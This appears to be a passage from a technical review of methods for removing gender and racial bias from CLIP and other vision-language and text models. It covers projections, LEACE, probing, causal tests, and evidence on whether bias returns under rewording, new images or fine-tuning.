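An editor can merge a fixed projection into W, the last stored matrix of a CLIP encoder. No single matrix can do what WRING does, because the length ‖r‖ isn't a linear function of the query and each query needs its own rotation. A fixed rotation of 45 degrees would turn a query along the men's axis, (1, 0), into the neutral (0.71, 0.71), but it would also turn an already neutral query into (0, 1), which is entirely female. Applying the same fixed rotation to both encoders would leave the bias unchanged, because all the angles between images and texts would stay the same.

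A closely related edit can be stored. If the columns of P span the gender subspace, as in the earlier projections, the editor replaces W with

(I − PPᵀ + wwᵀ)W

This removes the differences between the groups and keeps what their vectors share, but it doesn't restore the lost length. The example query becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.64, 0.48), with a length of 0.91, so its similarity to the race direction rises to 0.71, less than the 0.8 after full projection. This edit would also be a fairer comparison for WRING than the projection in the table, which removes the shared content too. Some of WRING's advantage may come from keeping that content rather than from the rotation.

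### The Whac-A-Mole problem

The name for this problem comes from work on image classifiers, not social bias. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studied shortcuts, which are clues that predict the right label in training but not in general. It introduced a dataset in which a classifier must tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time. Methods for reducing a classifier's reliance on one of these clues often increased its reliance on the other.

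A similar effect appeared in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark. Adding a watermark to the test pictures raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 52 points for a version trained to rely less on texture. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the 12-point difference is six pictures. Across all classes, the watermark lowered this version's accuracy by less than the ordinary model's (17 points, compared with 27), so not every measure shows that it relied more on the watermark.

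*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how removing a shortcut can hurt some groups and help others. Suppose a simple linear model chooses between "doctor" and "nurse" by adding up points for each clue, and a positive total means "doctor". A real doctor gets 2 points for relevant evidence. The model also adds 1.5 points if the person is old and subtracts 1.5 if they are young, and it adds 2.5 for a man and subtracts 2.5 for a woman.

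| Real doctor | Before | After removing the age clue |
|---|---|---|
| Older woman | 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1 (right) | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 (wrong) |
| Younger woman | 2 − 1.5 − 2.5 = −2 (wrong) | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 (wrong) |

The age bias had been offsetting the gender bias for older women. Alavi proves that in this model the accuracy of the worst-off group never falls when a shortcut is removed, although other groups can lose accuracy. The proof assumes that the clues are independent and that the model is retrained on data in which the removed clue is random. In simulations, the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. When only half of the training examples were edited, 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

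### A CLIP model debiased for gender

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, looked for such effects in CLIP. Their word list, So-B-IT, has 374 words, such as "terrorist", "ambitious" and "homemaker", that could be harmful if a model ties them to one group. For each word, they retrieved the 100 FairFace portraits that matched it best and checked their mix of genders and races. One of the four models they tested was DebiasCLIP, a ViT-B/16 debiased for gender with Berg and colleagues' method. It had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias.

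To see what had shifted, the researchers compared it with OpenAI's original CLIP. They measured how strongly each word was associated with a group:

association = (average similarity to the group − average similarity to everyone else) / standard deviation of all similarities

In the original model, "ambitious" and "rich" were most strongly associated with East Asian people. In DebiasCLIP, their association with white people was much stronger, and their association with Southeast Asian people was weaker. The difference between men and women shrank mainly among white people. For "terrorist", the difference grew among Middle Eastern people because the association became stronger for men and weaker for women. An average over all races would show only that gender bias had fallen.

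The comparison is seriously flawed because the original model was a ViT-B/32 and the debiased one was a ViT-B/16, so some of the differences may come from the architecture rather than the debiasing. The right control would have been the original ViT-B/16. The association score can also rise when the difference between races hasn't changed, because that difference is divided by a standard deviation, which shrinks if debiasing removes the variation due to gender. For example, a difference of 0.01 gives a score of 0.50 when the standard deviation is 0.020 and 0.63 when it is 0.016. The mix of races in the top 100 isn't affected by the standard deviation, though it does depend on the architecture.

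Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that tests must be intersectional, meaning that they must examine combinations of attributes, such as Middle Eastern women, as well as each attribute separately. Suppose a search returns 50 white men and 50 Black women. Gender and race are both balanced, but white women and Black men are missing. The audit found a real example in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, where more than half of the results for "homemaker" were Indian women.

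Such tests need more data. FairFace's two genders and seven races make 14 combinations, so a fair top 100 would contain about seven people from each, and chance alone would often produce four or ten. *LightFair* (2025) tests only six combinations of gender and race, using the image generator Stable Diffusion with separate gender and race add-ons loaded together.

### Three different side effects

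An edit can move a bias from one label to another while the attribute stays the same. In the ablation of CLIP's heads, for example, accuracy rose for female doctors but fell for nurses. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) found a similar effect with prompts instead of edits. Asking OpenAI's video generator to avoid bias made male-dominated occupations more balanced but made nurses and elementary school teachers even more female. An average over occupations can hide this displacement, but a table of true labels against predicted labels reveals it.

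Reducing one bias can also strengthen another because the same component affects both. In the DeBiasLens experiments, for example, switching off age features left CLIP's image encoder with more racial skew than switching off random features did. The broadest evidence comes from text-only models. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods, including the weight edit BiasEdit, to ten language models. Each experiment targeted one of gender, race, religion or profession and tested all four. The score for the target improved significantly in 20.6% of 160 experiments, and scores for the other categories worsened significantly in 31.5% of 480 tests. This score combines stereotyping with the ability to tell sensible sentences from irrelevant ones, so some of the harm is general damage to the model rather than stronger stereotyping. BiasEdit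 reduced the targeted stereotype most often, in 72.5% of its runs, but its results varied the most.

The remaining effect is the amplification in the opening example, which can happen even without a shared component. Whatever the edit leaves behind makes up a larger share of the vector, so the edit can strengthen associations that nobody thought to measure. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that removing five directions for one attribute usually changed a probe's accuracy on other attributes by less than one percentage point. This suggests that little information about those attributes was lost, but it doesn't rule out amplification, because a probe can predict race equally well before and after race gains influence.

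### Would a single merged target avoid this?

OmniDebias merges the bias directions for several attributes and removes them together, which might prevent the edits from working against each other. The comparison by Lin, Yuan and colleagues offers some support. When Janus described images, OmniDebias reduced the skew for gender, race and age. Two other methods also targeted all three at once, but each made at least one worse. Fine-tuning on balanced data cut the skew from 0.22 to 0.04 for gender and from 0.25 to 0.04 for race, but raised it from 0.40 to 0.44 for age. SDID, which steers activations, lowered the skew for age to 0.32 but raised it for race to 0.44.

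These results make transfer between the listed attributes less of a worry, but they provide little evidence about the other two effects. The scores are averages over labels, so displacement could go unnoticed. The edit is still a projection, so it can amplify the biases that remain, and socioeconomic status was the only attribute held out to check for this. Some evidence also suggests that biases differ too much to share a remedy. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* reports that a way of choosing features that reduced gender and racial bias increased bias by 75.5% when applied to education.

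A stronger test would leave out one attribute when finding the merged directions, measure bias on that attribute, and repeat this for each attribute. It would add attributes such as religion and disability, neutral concepts such as the background of a picture, and a control that removes random directions. It would also need signed results for each label and each combination of attributes. That would require far more pictures, since Lin, Yuan and colleagues' image-to-text test has only about four for each combination of concept, race, gender and age group.

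## Is the bias erased from the model's representations or only hidden?

An edit can improve every output score while the model still represents gender as clearly as before. To test for this, researchers run the edited model on pictures of men and women, record its activations, and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from them. They test the probe on other pictures and compare its accuracy with chance and with that of a probe trained the same way on the unedited model. If 70% of the test pictures show men, always guessing "man" scores 70%, so a probe that scores 70% is no evidence that the model still represents gender.

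The result also depends on the type of probe. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network (an MLP), can also use nonlinear combinations of activations, so it may find information that a linear probe misses.

### Debiased word vectors that still cluster by stereotype

The best-known warning about hidden bias comes from work on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias from these vectors. Hard-debiasing deletes the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along a gender direction, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". GN-GloVe trains new vectors that concentrate gender information in the last coordinate, which users can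 drop.

Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and took the 500 words most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women in the original vectors. They then sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words after hard-debiasing and 85.6% with GN-GloVe. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after hard-debiasing and 96.5% with GN-GloVe.

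Removing the gender direction changes how close a word is to "he" and "she", but hardly changes how close it is to other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A program that screens job applications could learn a preference from these patterns without using any explicitly gendered word.

Some of the clustering probably reflects the words' ordinary meanings. The words most associated with men included "rookie" and "training camp", while those most associated with women included "bra" and "breastfeeding", so topic alone would separate many of them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, point out that "chemist" may be close to other male-associated words just because those words are also about science.

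### From repeated projections to LEACE

Ravfogel and colleagues developed iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the direction it uses. Subspace Projection Debiasing later applied this method to CLIP. On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, with chance at about 50%. After ten rounds, accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions that people had chosen from word pairs. Gender therefore affects the vectors in ways that people don't easily anticipate.

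An MLP still recovered the gender association with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds, but a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors. So when one nonlinear probe fails, that is weak evidence that the information is gone.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, which removes the difference between the two groups' average vectors, can achieve comparable protection against linear classifiers. *LEACE* (2023) explains why this works by proving that a linear probe trained with a standard loss can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average vector. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so when these vectors are equal, the probe's average score is the same for every group.

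Among all edits of the form "multiply by a matrix and add a constant", LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two groups, it computes

v′ = v − S⁻¹uuᵀS(v − μ)

Here μ is the average of all vectors, and S rescales the vectors so that they have the same variance in every direction. The unit vector u points along the difference between the groups after this rescaling. If μ is zero and S changes nothing, the formula becomes the ordinary projection (I − uuᵀ)v. *MidSteer* (2026) uses this fact to show that erasing a concept by steering activations is a special case of LEACE.

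### What equal averages can hide

Suppose one activation is −1 or 1 for people in group A and −3 or 3 for people in group B, with each value equally common. Both groups average 0. A logistic regression, the usual linear probe, learns a weight of zero and gives everyone the same probability. But the rule "absolute value above 2" identifies group B perfectly.

A later layer could apply this rule. One MLP neuron can compute x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and another can do the same for −x, so their sum is the absolute value of x. LEACE's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the nonlinear layers that follow an edit.

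It doesn't guarantee balanced search results either. If a search ranked people by this activation, the top quarter would all be from group B, even though both groups have the same average score. MaxSkew would then reach ln 2, its maximum for two equally large groups.

It may be impossible to protect against all nonlinear probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifiers in the repeated procedure with neural networks and uses their gradients to decide what to remove. But *LEACE* notes that earlier erasers built for one type of nonlinear classifier didn't work well against others. It conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors requires detailed knowledge of how the data was generated.

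### Probes of debiased CLIP models

In *DeAR*, Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023) trained a small module that adds a correction to CLIP's image vectors without changing CLIP's weights. They first trained a classifier to predict race, gender and age from the original vectors, then froze it. They then trained the module to make this classifier uncertain while keeping the new vectors close to the old ones. When they used CLIP to search FairFace for images matching positive descriptions of people, the module reduced gender MaxSkew from 0.29 to 0.17.

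Seth and colleagues present a two-dimensional map, in which the groups overlap more than before, as evidence that the vectors no longer contain the protected attributes. They also show that the model attends less to faces and more to objects such as a stethoscope. On CIFAR-100, the error rate for the class "man" rose from 45% to 71%, which they also consider a sign of success. They don't report how accurately a new classifier trained on the corrected vectors can predict the protected attributes, which would be a more direct test.

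A new classifier might well recover gender from the corrected vectors. Suppose the gender component is 1 for men and −1 for women, and the correction shrinks it to 0.01 and −0.01. The frozen classifier's predictions become uncertain, but a new classifier can multiply the component by 100. DeAR's correction for CLIP is a linear function of the original vector, so another linear function can undo it unless it cancels a direction exactly. Seth and colleagues also tried training the classifier together with the module, which lets the classifier adapt. The training failed to converge, and on their own test photographs gender MaxSkew for positive descriptions rose from 0.09 to 0.18.

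Zhao and colleagues, who developed Subspace Projection Debiasing, did train new linear probes. Each row of the table gives the probes' accuracy for the attribute that the method was meant to remove, using FairFace images processed by CLIP ViT-B/32. SFID is the earlier method that replaces single coordinates.

| Attribute | Original | SFID | 1 direction removed | 5 directions removed | 10 directions removed | Chance if groups are equal |
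|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94.7% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% | 50.0% |
| Race | 71.4% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| Age | 60.2% | 59.6% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 11.1% |

Removing one direction barely changed the probes' accuracy. After five directions were removed, the probe still predicted gender well above chance. The age result is harder to interpret, because 11.1% is the right baseline only if all nine age groups are the same size. If the largest group made up 30% of the faces, always guessing that group would be as accurate as the probe.

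Low probe accuracy can also indicate general damage. Removing ten age directions reduced the gender probe's accuracy to 55.5%, further than removing ten gender directions did. Removing the same number of random directions as a control would help to distinguish targeted erasure from damage.

These probes were all linear, so they don't rule out recovery by a nonlinear probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both linear and nonlinear probes after applying LEACE to CLIP ViT-B/32 and three other image encoders. It used 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA and treated one attribute in each pair as sensitive, though many of these, such as high cheekbones, aren't protected attributes. It measured AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random person with the attribute than to a random person without it, where 0.5 is chance.

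On the data used to fit LEACE, the linear probes scored exactly 0.5, which is chance, as the theory requires. On photographs of other people, they averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the encoder, while the MLPs averaged between 0.86 and 0.90. A linear probe scoring at chance on the fitting data is therefore almost no evidence of erasure. He and colleagues took CLIP's vectors from just before the last stored matrix is applied, so their figures may not apply exactly to the vectors CLIP uses for search.

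### Gender can reappear within an occupation

Suppose a feature is 1 for female doctors and male nurses and 0 for male doctors and female nurses, and all four groups are the same size. Half of the women and half of the men have a 1, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can predict gender from this feature alone. Among doctors, however, the feature reveals gender perfectly. A model that combines it with occupation could treat male and female doctors differently.

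Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender might be undetectable across a whole dataset but detectable among nurses, so in one version of their method they trained each classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. The problem is sometimes unavoidable, as He and colleagues prove. If gender and occupation are associated in the data, no edit can hide gender from linear probes both overall and within each occupation while keeping occupation linearly readable.

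To see why, suppose that 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and that an activation is 1 for nurses and 0 for doctors. Its average is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. The eraser can equalize the averages by subtracting 0.6 from every woman's value. But the activation is then 0.4 for female nurses and still 1 for male nurses, so the edit has created a gender difference among nurses.

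This may help explain a result from biographies processed by BERT. *LEACE* reduced linear gender prediction to chance, and the typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. A linear classifier could still treat men and women in the same profession differently, even though gender was linearly undetectable overall.

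He and colleagues offer a version of LEACE that makes the group averages equal within each task label instead of overall. It needs group and task labels for the fitting data, but not for later inputs. They also recommend testing nonlinear probes separately within each task label.

### Information that is present but unused

A successful gender probe doesn't show that gender affects the model's answers. CLIP's score for a label depends on the image vector's length and its component along the label's text vector. If gender affects only a direction at right angles to the text vectors for "doctor" and "nurse", and not the length, a probe can detect gender but gender can't change which of those two labels CLIP chooses.

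A model's outputs can also become fairer while gender remains easy to decode from its representations, as happened when SFID reduced search skew in CLIP ViT-B/32. Erasing more does not always make the results fairer. In a CLIP ResNet-50, removing ten directions instead of five left the skew at about 0.12 and made the search slightly less accurate.

A failed gender probe doesn't show that the bias is gone either, because a model can still stereotype people by their clothing or surroundings. A good probe should be able to use clothing if it differs between men and women in the probe's data, but FairFace pictures are cropped to the face. A probe trained on them can't test whether CLIP treats a person in scrubs as a nurse, or whether this affects women more because more of the women in a collection wear scrubs. The probe needs pictures like those the model will process in use.

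### Testing for the stereotype when the model should recognise gender

OmniDebias is designed to remove the link between gender and occupation while keeping gender information. A gender probe should succeed before and after such an edit, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the edit worked.

A better probe would try to predict the occupation from the difference between the model's activations for a man and for a woman. Researchers could take counterfactual pairs, such as a male and a female CEO in similar clothes in the same office, subtract one activation vector from the other, and train a classifier to tell whether the difference came from CEOs or nurses. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the differences were (4, 1) for CEOs and (4, −1) for nurses before the edit, and (4, 0) for both afterwards. The classifier's accuracy would therefore fall from 100% to chance.

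With more occupations, the classifier could predict whether people stereotype a job as male or female. The test should use jobs and settings that were not used in the edit or to train the classifier, so that it can't succeed by memorising them. Some differences will be harmless, such as the styles of suit that men and women wear. Running the same test on settings with no obvious gender stereotype, such as a bus stop and a library, would show how much accuracy these differences can produce.

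Another option is to train a gender probe on images of people in neutral settings and apply it to images of workers whose gender isn't visible. If the probe labels most of the nurses female and most of the CEOs male, the model still associates these jobs with gender. Both tests should include nonlinear probes, since linear ones could miss an association encoded nonlinearly.

### Restoring and swapping activations

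Probes test what information is present. Causal tests, such as the ablation of head L23H4, change that information and measure the effect on the answer. Yasser and colleagues conclude from their ablations that CLIP's classifier used the demographic information in the selected heads, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

After a projection, researchers could put the removed component back. If r is an activation vector in the edited model, r₀ is the original model's vector for the same picture, and the columns of P span the removed directions, the restored vector is

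r + PPᵀr₀

If restoring the removed directions makes the edited model call female doctors "nurses" again, those directions contributed to that error. If restoring them has no more effect than adding a random vector of the same size, the improvement probably came from something else, such as general damage to the model.

Restoring a component tests what the edit removed. To test what remains, researchers could run the edited model on matching pictures of a male and a female doctor and copy part of the activations from one run into the other. Copying a whole layer would reproduce the other picture's answer, so the swap should cover only a small part, such as one head's output or the component that a gender probe uses. The table shows how to interpret the two tests together.

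| Can a probe predict gender? | Does the swap change "nurse" to "doctor"? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model still uses a difference between the two people, probably gender |
| Yes | No | Gender is present, but this part of the model doesn't use it for this question |
| No | Yes | The probe missed gender, or the swap transferred something else, such as clothing |
| No | No | No sign of the bias in this part of the model, for these pictures and this question |

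Experiments on text-only models show that probes and causal tests can give different results. *LEACE* reports that erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from single layers of BERT had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect in layer 11. But linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. Someone who relied on probes alone to decide which layer to edit might therefore choose the wrong one.

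In the same paper, erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This random control shows that the increase came from losing that information, not just from altering the representations. A similar comparison for gender and occupation in an edited VLM would be much stronger evidence than a gender probe.

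## Does the bias return under other prompts, tasks or further training?

An edited model can pass its developers' test and still show the bias when someone rewords the question, asks for another kind of answer, uses different pictures or trains the model further. Few researchers have checked this for weight edits in VLMs. Most of the evidence comes from activation interventions, unedited models and text-only language models, so we know more about how a bias could return than how often it does.

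### Rewording the question

Only some edits still reduce bias when the prompt is reworded. Girrbach and colleagues, whose study used 648 prompt variants, reduced bias on wordings absent from the training data. But when Yan and colleagues made edits for one stereotyped sentence at a time, the edits rarely carried over to paraphrases.

Sasse and colleagues made the VisoGender test harder by changing its questions to misstate people's gender. For example, a question about a male doctor with a female patient would mention "this image of a woman helping a man". On pictures of one person, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6-34B fell from 98.7% to 80.2%. On pictures of two people, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B fell from 77.1% to 50.1%, and its accuracy gap in favour of men grew from 0.34 to 0.70. A model that followed the false text equally often for men and women would become less accurate without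 favouring either, so the wider gap shows a male default that was less visible with the ordinary questions. Some of the other reported gaps are doubtful. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B is reported to have a gap of 0.42 at 93% accuracy, which is impossible if the pictures show about equal numbers of men and women.

These LLaVA models were unedited, but Sasse and colleagues also used the altered questions to test their steering of PaliGemma 2. In the version that takes larger images, the same setting worked best for both ordinary and misleading questions about one person. It cut the gap from 0.89 to 0.03 with ordinary questions, but only from 0.83 to 0.35 with misleading ones. In the version that takes smaller images, the best setting had a strength of −40 for ordinary questions, but a strength of +40 and a different steering rule for misleading ones. Even these results are optimistic, because the researchers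 chose each setting using the same test set on which they reported its results.

Researchers have studied answer order and language less. A model that always picks option A can look fair or biased depending on which answer comes first. Translation can also change the question. The German words for "doctor" and "nurse", for instance, usually indicate gender, so an edit that works in English may fail in German. The VLM experiments described here don't test this.

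### One intervention, several kinds of question

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested geodesic-gated spherical steering (GGSS) on several formats. GGSS changes activations in generative VLMs without editing the weights. It acts on the output of the connecting layer, which represents a picture as a set of vectors called visual tokens. To find directions for race and gender, the researchers compared the activations for real photographs that differed only in the face.

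When the model runs, GGSS rotates each token towards a version without those directions and keeps the token's length the same:

rotation = α × g × θ

Here θ is the angle between the token and its target, and α is the overall strength. The factor g lies between 0.3 and 1 and is larger for tokens with a strong race or gender signal. If θ is 20 degrees, g is 0.5 and α is 1, the token turns by 10 degrees. For the same θ, if g is 1 and α is 1.5, it turns by 30 degrees and overshoots the target.

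The table shows scores before and after steering, where 0 means no measured bias. The first test measures how much the model's answers about a person's salary or education differ by race. In the second, the model chooses which of two versions of the same person, differing in race, earns more. The third measures the gap between men and women in how often the model correctly recognises a nurse or doctor.

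| Model | Multiple choice (race) | Choice between two faces (race) | Nurse or doctor (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 25.8 → 16.9 | 0.243 → 0.096 | 0.425 → 0.125 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 8.7 → 1.4 | 0 → 0 | 0.600 → 0.025 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.9 → 8.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.625 → 0.050 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 14.7 → 5.1 | 0.368 → 0.154 | 0.400 → 0.175 |

Every score above zero fell. The LLaVA models' scores of zero may not mean they are fair, because a model that always chose the first face could also score zero.

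Sun and colleagues chose one strength for each model using the same tests from which they report results. When they instead chose the strength using four of the eight underlying people and tested it on the other four, the average reduction was smaller in three of the four models. It was about 30% instead of 55% in Pixtral-12B, and about 50% instead of 90% in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B.

Testing in only one format can miss bias that appears in another. The researchers adapted a competing method, Ravfogel and colleagues' repeated projection, to the same layer. In Pixtral-12B, it lowered racial bias by 98% on the multiple-choice question but raised it by 22% when the model had to choose between two faces.

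In the test closest to a hiring decision, the model had to suggest a numerical salary. GGSS narrowed the gap between the salaries suggested for men and women from 88,000 to 55,000 in Qwen3-VL-4B and from 144,000 to 33,000 in Pixtral-12B. The uncertainty was large because the test used only ten biographies, and Sun and colleagues treat the result as supporting evidence only.

### The cost in recognition

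GGSS can also stop a model from recognising the attribute. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, with race and gender steered separately.

| Strength α | Race recognised | Reduction in racial bias (multiple choice) | Gender recognised | Reduction in nurse-doctor gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | – | 97.5% | – |
| 0.5 | 76.2% | 55% | 96.3% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 20.0% | 65% | 42.5% | 56% |

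The main results for this model use a strength of 1.5. At that strength, the model recognised race no better than chance among the five groups, and gender slightly worse than chance. A strength of 0.5 achieved most of the reduction in racial bias with little loss of recognition, but almost none of the reduction in gender bias. The improvement on nurses and doctors may therefore depend on making the model unable to recognise gender.

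Accuracy on MMStar, a general test, changed by at most 0.6 percentage points in any of the four models, so it did not reveal the loss. The models could mostly still recognize the attribute that GGSS wasn't targeting. The main exception was LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, where steering for race cut gender recognition from 93.8% to 81.2%.

Unlike with a weight edit, users who need descriptions that mention gender can at least switch GGSS off or lower its strength.

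### Why fairness instructions are unreliable

Sun and colleagues also told the models not to let race, ethnicity or gender influence the answer. On the multiple-choice question, this instruction reduced racial bias by 66% in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B but increased it by 85% in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B. In Pixtral-12B, the instruction reduced bias by 27% on the multiple-choice question but increased it by 16% on the choice between two faces.

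The experiment doesn't establish why. One likely reason is that the models were told to use only relevant visual evidence, and a face contains none about salary, so a model that must pick an answer can still fall back on a stereotype. The instruction also leaves the image features unchanged and works only if the model follows it. Sasse and colleagues found that even their best debiasing prompt had no effect on PaliGemma 2. They used pretrained versions of the model, which may be poor at following instructions.

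### From multiple choice to free description

*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model chooses its next word. The method shifts the image features towards another gender or race, which gives a counterfactual version of the picture without generating a new image. It then combines the word scores from both versions at the layer where the scores differ most. For example, if "lawyer" scores 2 for a man and 0 for a woman, the combined score with equal weights is 1 for both.

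The table shows bias before and after. The rows use different scales, so only changes within a row are comparable.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL | InternVL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two occupations (gender) | 23.2 → 7.9 | 15.7 → 4.1 | 16.2 → 9.1 |
| Choosing a face for an occupation (race) | 5.5 → 2.8 | 5.3 → 2.4 | 3.5 → 2.1 |
| Stereotyped words in free descriptions (gender) | 9.3 → 5.3 | 11.7 → 6.5 | 9.3 → 6.8 |

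The method therefore works on both fixed choices and free text, but Xiao and colleagues tuned its strength separately on a tenth of each test set. A lasting weight edit would need one setting for all three tasks, and the results don't show that a single setting would work.

They compared it with a projection that removes a gender subspace from the image features. In LLaVA-1.5, the projection barely changed the choice between occupations (23.2 to 22.4). In free descriptions, it slightly widened the difference in stereotyped words (9.3 to 9.7) but narrowed the difference in positive tone (1.7% to 1.0%).

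Free text also needs an accuracy check. In the researchers' own example, their method removed the word "attractive" from LLaVA-1.5's description of a female CEO. But she wore a brown jacket and a white shirt in the original description and a pink and white outfit in the new one, so at least one of them was wrong.

### Low bias in answers, stereotypes in sentences

A text-only model can appear almost unbiased in one test format and biased in another. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Acmite* that Qwen3-4B had almost no gender bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions, scoring 0.14 on a scale from −100 to 100. Yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57.5% of CrowS-Pairs comparisons and 67.5% of StereoSet comparisons, where a neutral model would score 50%.

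Qwen3-4B chose "can't be determined" for 91.5% of the ambiguous questions, but the sentence tests don't include that option. A model can therefore learn when to withhold an answer and still assign the stereotype a higher probability.

The same tests gave conflicting results for BiasEdit, Xu and colleagues' weight edit. In Phi-4-mini, it brought the CrowS-Pairs score closer to neutral, from 59.1% to 53.3%, but moved the StereoSet score further away, from 67.5% to 71.2%. The edited model also preferred meaningful sentences to meaningless ones much less often (74.6%, down from 93.9%), so part of the apparent gain on CrowS-Pairs may come from general damage to the model.

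### Different pictures

Debiasing that works on cropped faces may do little for full-body photographs. Zhang and colleagues' add-on module for four sizes of CLIP reduced gender MaxSkew by 28 to 63% on the cropped faces in FairFace, but by only 2 to 7% on the full-body photographs in FACET.

An intervention can even increase bias on new pictures. After CLIP-clip deleted coordinates from ViT-B/32 that were chosen using another set of faces, UTKFace, gender MaxSkew on FairFace rose from 0.138 to 0.253. It also rose on UTKFace itself, from 0.066 to 0.098, so the method failed even without a change of data, though the increase was larger on FairFace.

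A single average can hide such differences within one collection of pictures. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 29 unedited CLIP models matched pictures of men and pictures of women with their captions, first overall and then within groups of similar pictures. The models' ranking by overall gender bias had a correlation of 0.59 with their ranking on watermarked pictures, but −0.01 on sports pictures and −0.12 on pictures with guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest bias overall had the highest bias on guitar pictures. Some groups may have contained little more than 100 pictures, so chance probably explains part of these differences in ranking.

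### Further training

Developers often build on a model that someone else released, so an edit may have to survive further training. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this with RoBERTa, a text-only model. They projected a bias subspace out of its word embeddings, then fine-tuned the model to identify people's occupations from online biographies.

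The projection reduced the link between occupations and pronouns before fine-tuning, but the final classifier was about as biased as before. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose pronouns were "he/him" as one whose pronouns were "she/her". The biographies it read did not include those pronouns, so it must have used other clues, such as the word "mother".

The fine-tuning data explained the final bias better than the original model's bias did. Even a RoBERTa model that started from random weights had a very similar pattern of bias across occupations (correlation of 0.93). But balancing the number of men's and women's biographies in each occupation hardly helped, so unequal numbers were not the only cause.

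Pretraining can still affect bias after fine-tuning. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model remained biased against those terms, while a model without pretraining lost the bias.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes a more promising approach. It fine-tunes a language model with a debiasing objective on one or more tasks, then replaces the final classification layer and fine-tunes the model on a new task without debiasing. Steed and colleagues cite it as evidence that debiasing a model first can reduce bias in later tasks. Perhaps this debiasing lasts better than their own projection because it trains the encoder, whereas the projection changed only the word embeddings.

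### Putting CLIP inside a larger model

CLIP's biases affect its results when it is used without further training. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that biases in the embeddings of CLIP and BLIP-2 carry over to image-text retrieval.

The link is much less clear once CLIP becomes part of a generative VLM. Ramos and colleagues took ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to the same language model, Phi-3, training only the connecting layer. They compared bias in the original CLIP models with bias in the finished systems' captions and answers. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link.

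Ramos and colleagues suggest that training makes the models more alike, because every connecting layer must adapt to the same frozen language model. The average similarity between the models' representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994. If they are right, debiasing CLIP may do little for a VLM later built on it.

Results from Sasse and colleagues also suggest that an encoder's bias does not reliably predict the bias of the whole system. Their three LLaVA-1.6 models use the same CLIP encoder. They compared how often different groups received each age label, using the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest, where 1 means equal. The LLaVA models were less equal than CLIP alone by gender (0.49 to 0.66, compared with 0.82) but more equal by race (0.50 to 0.54, compared with 0.37).

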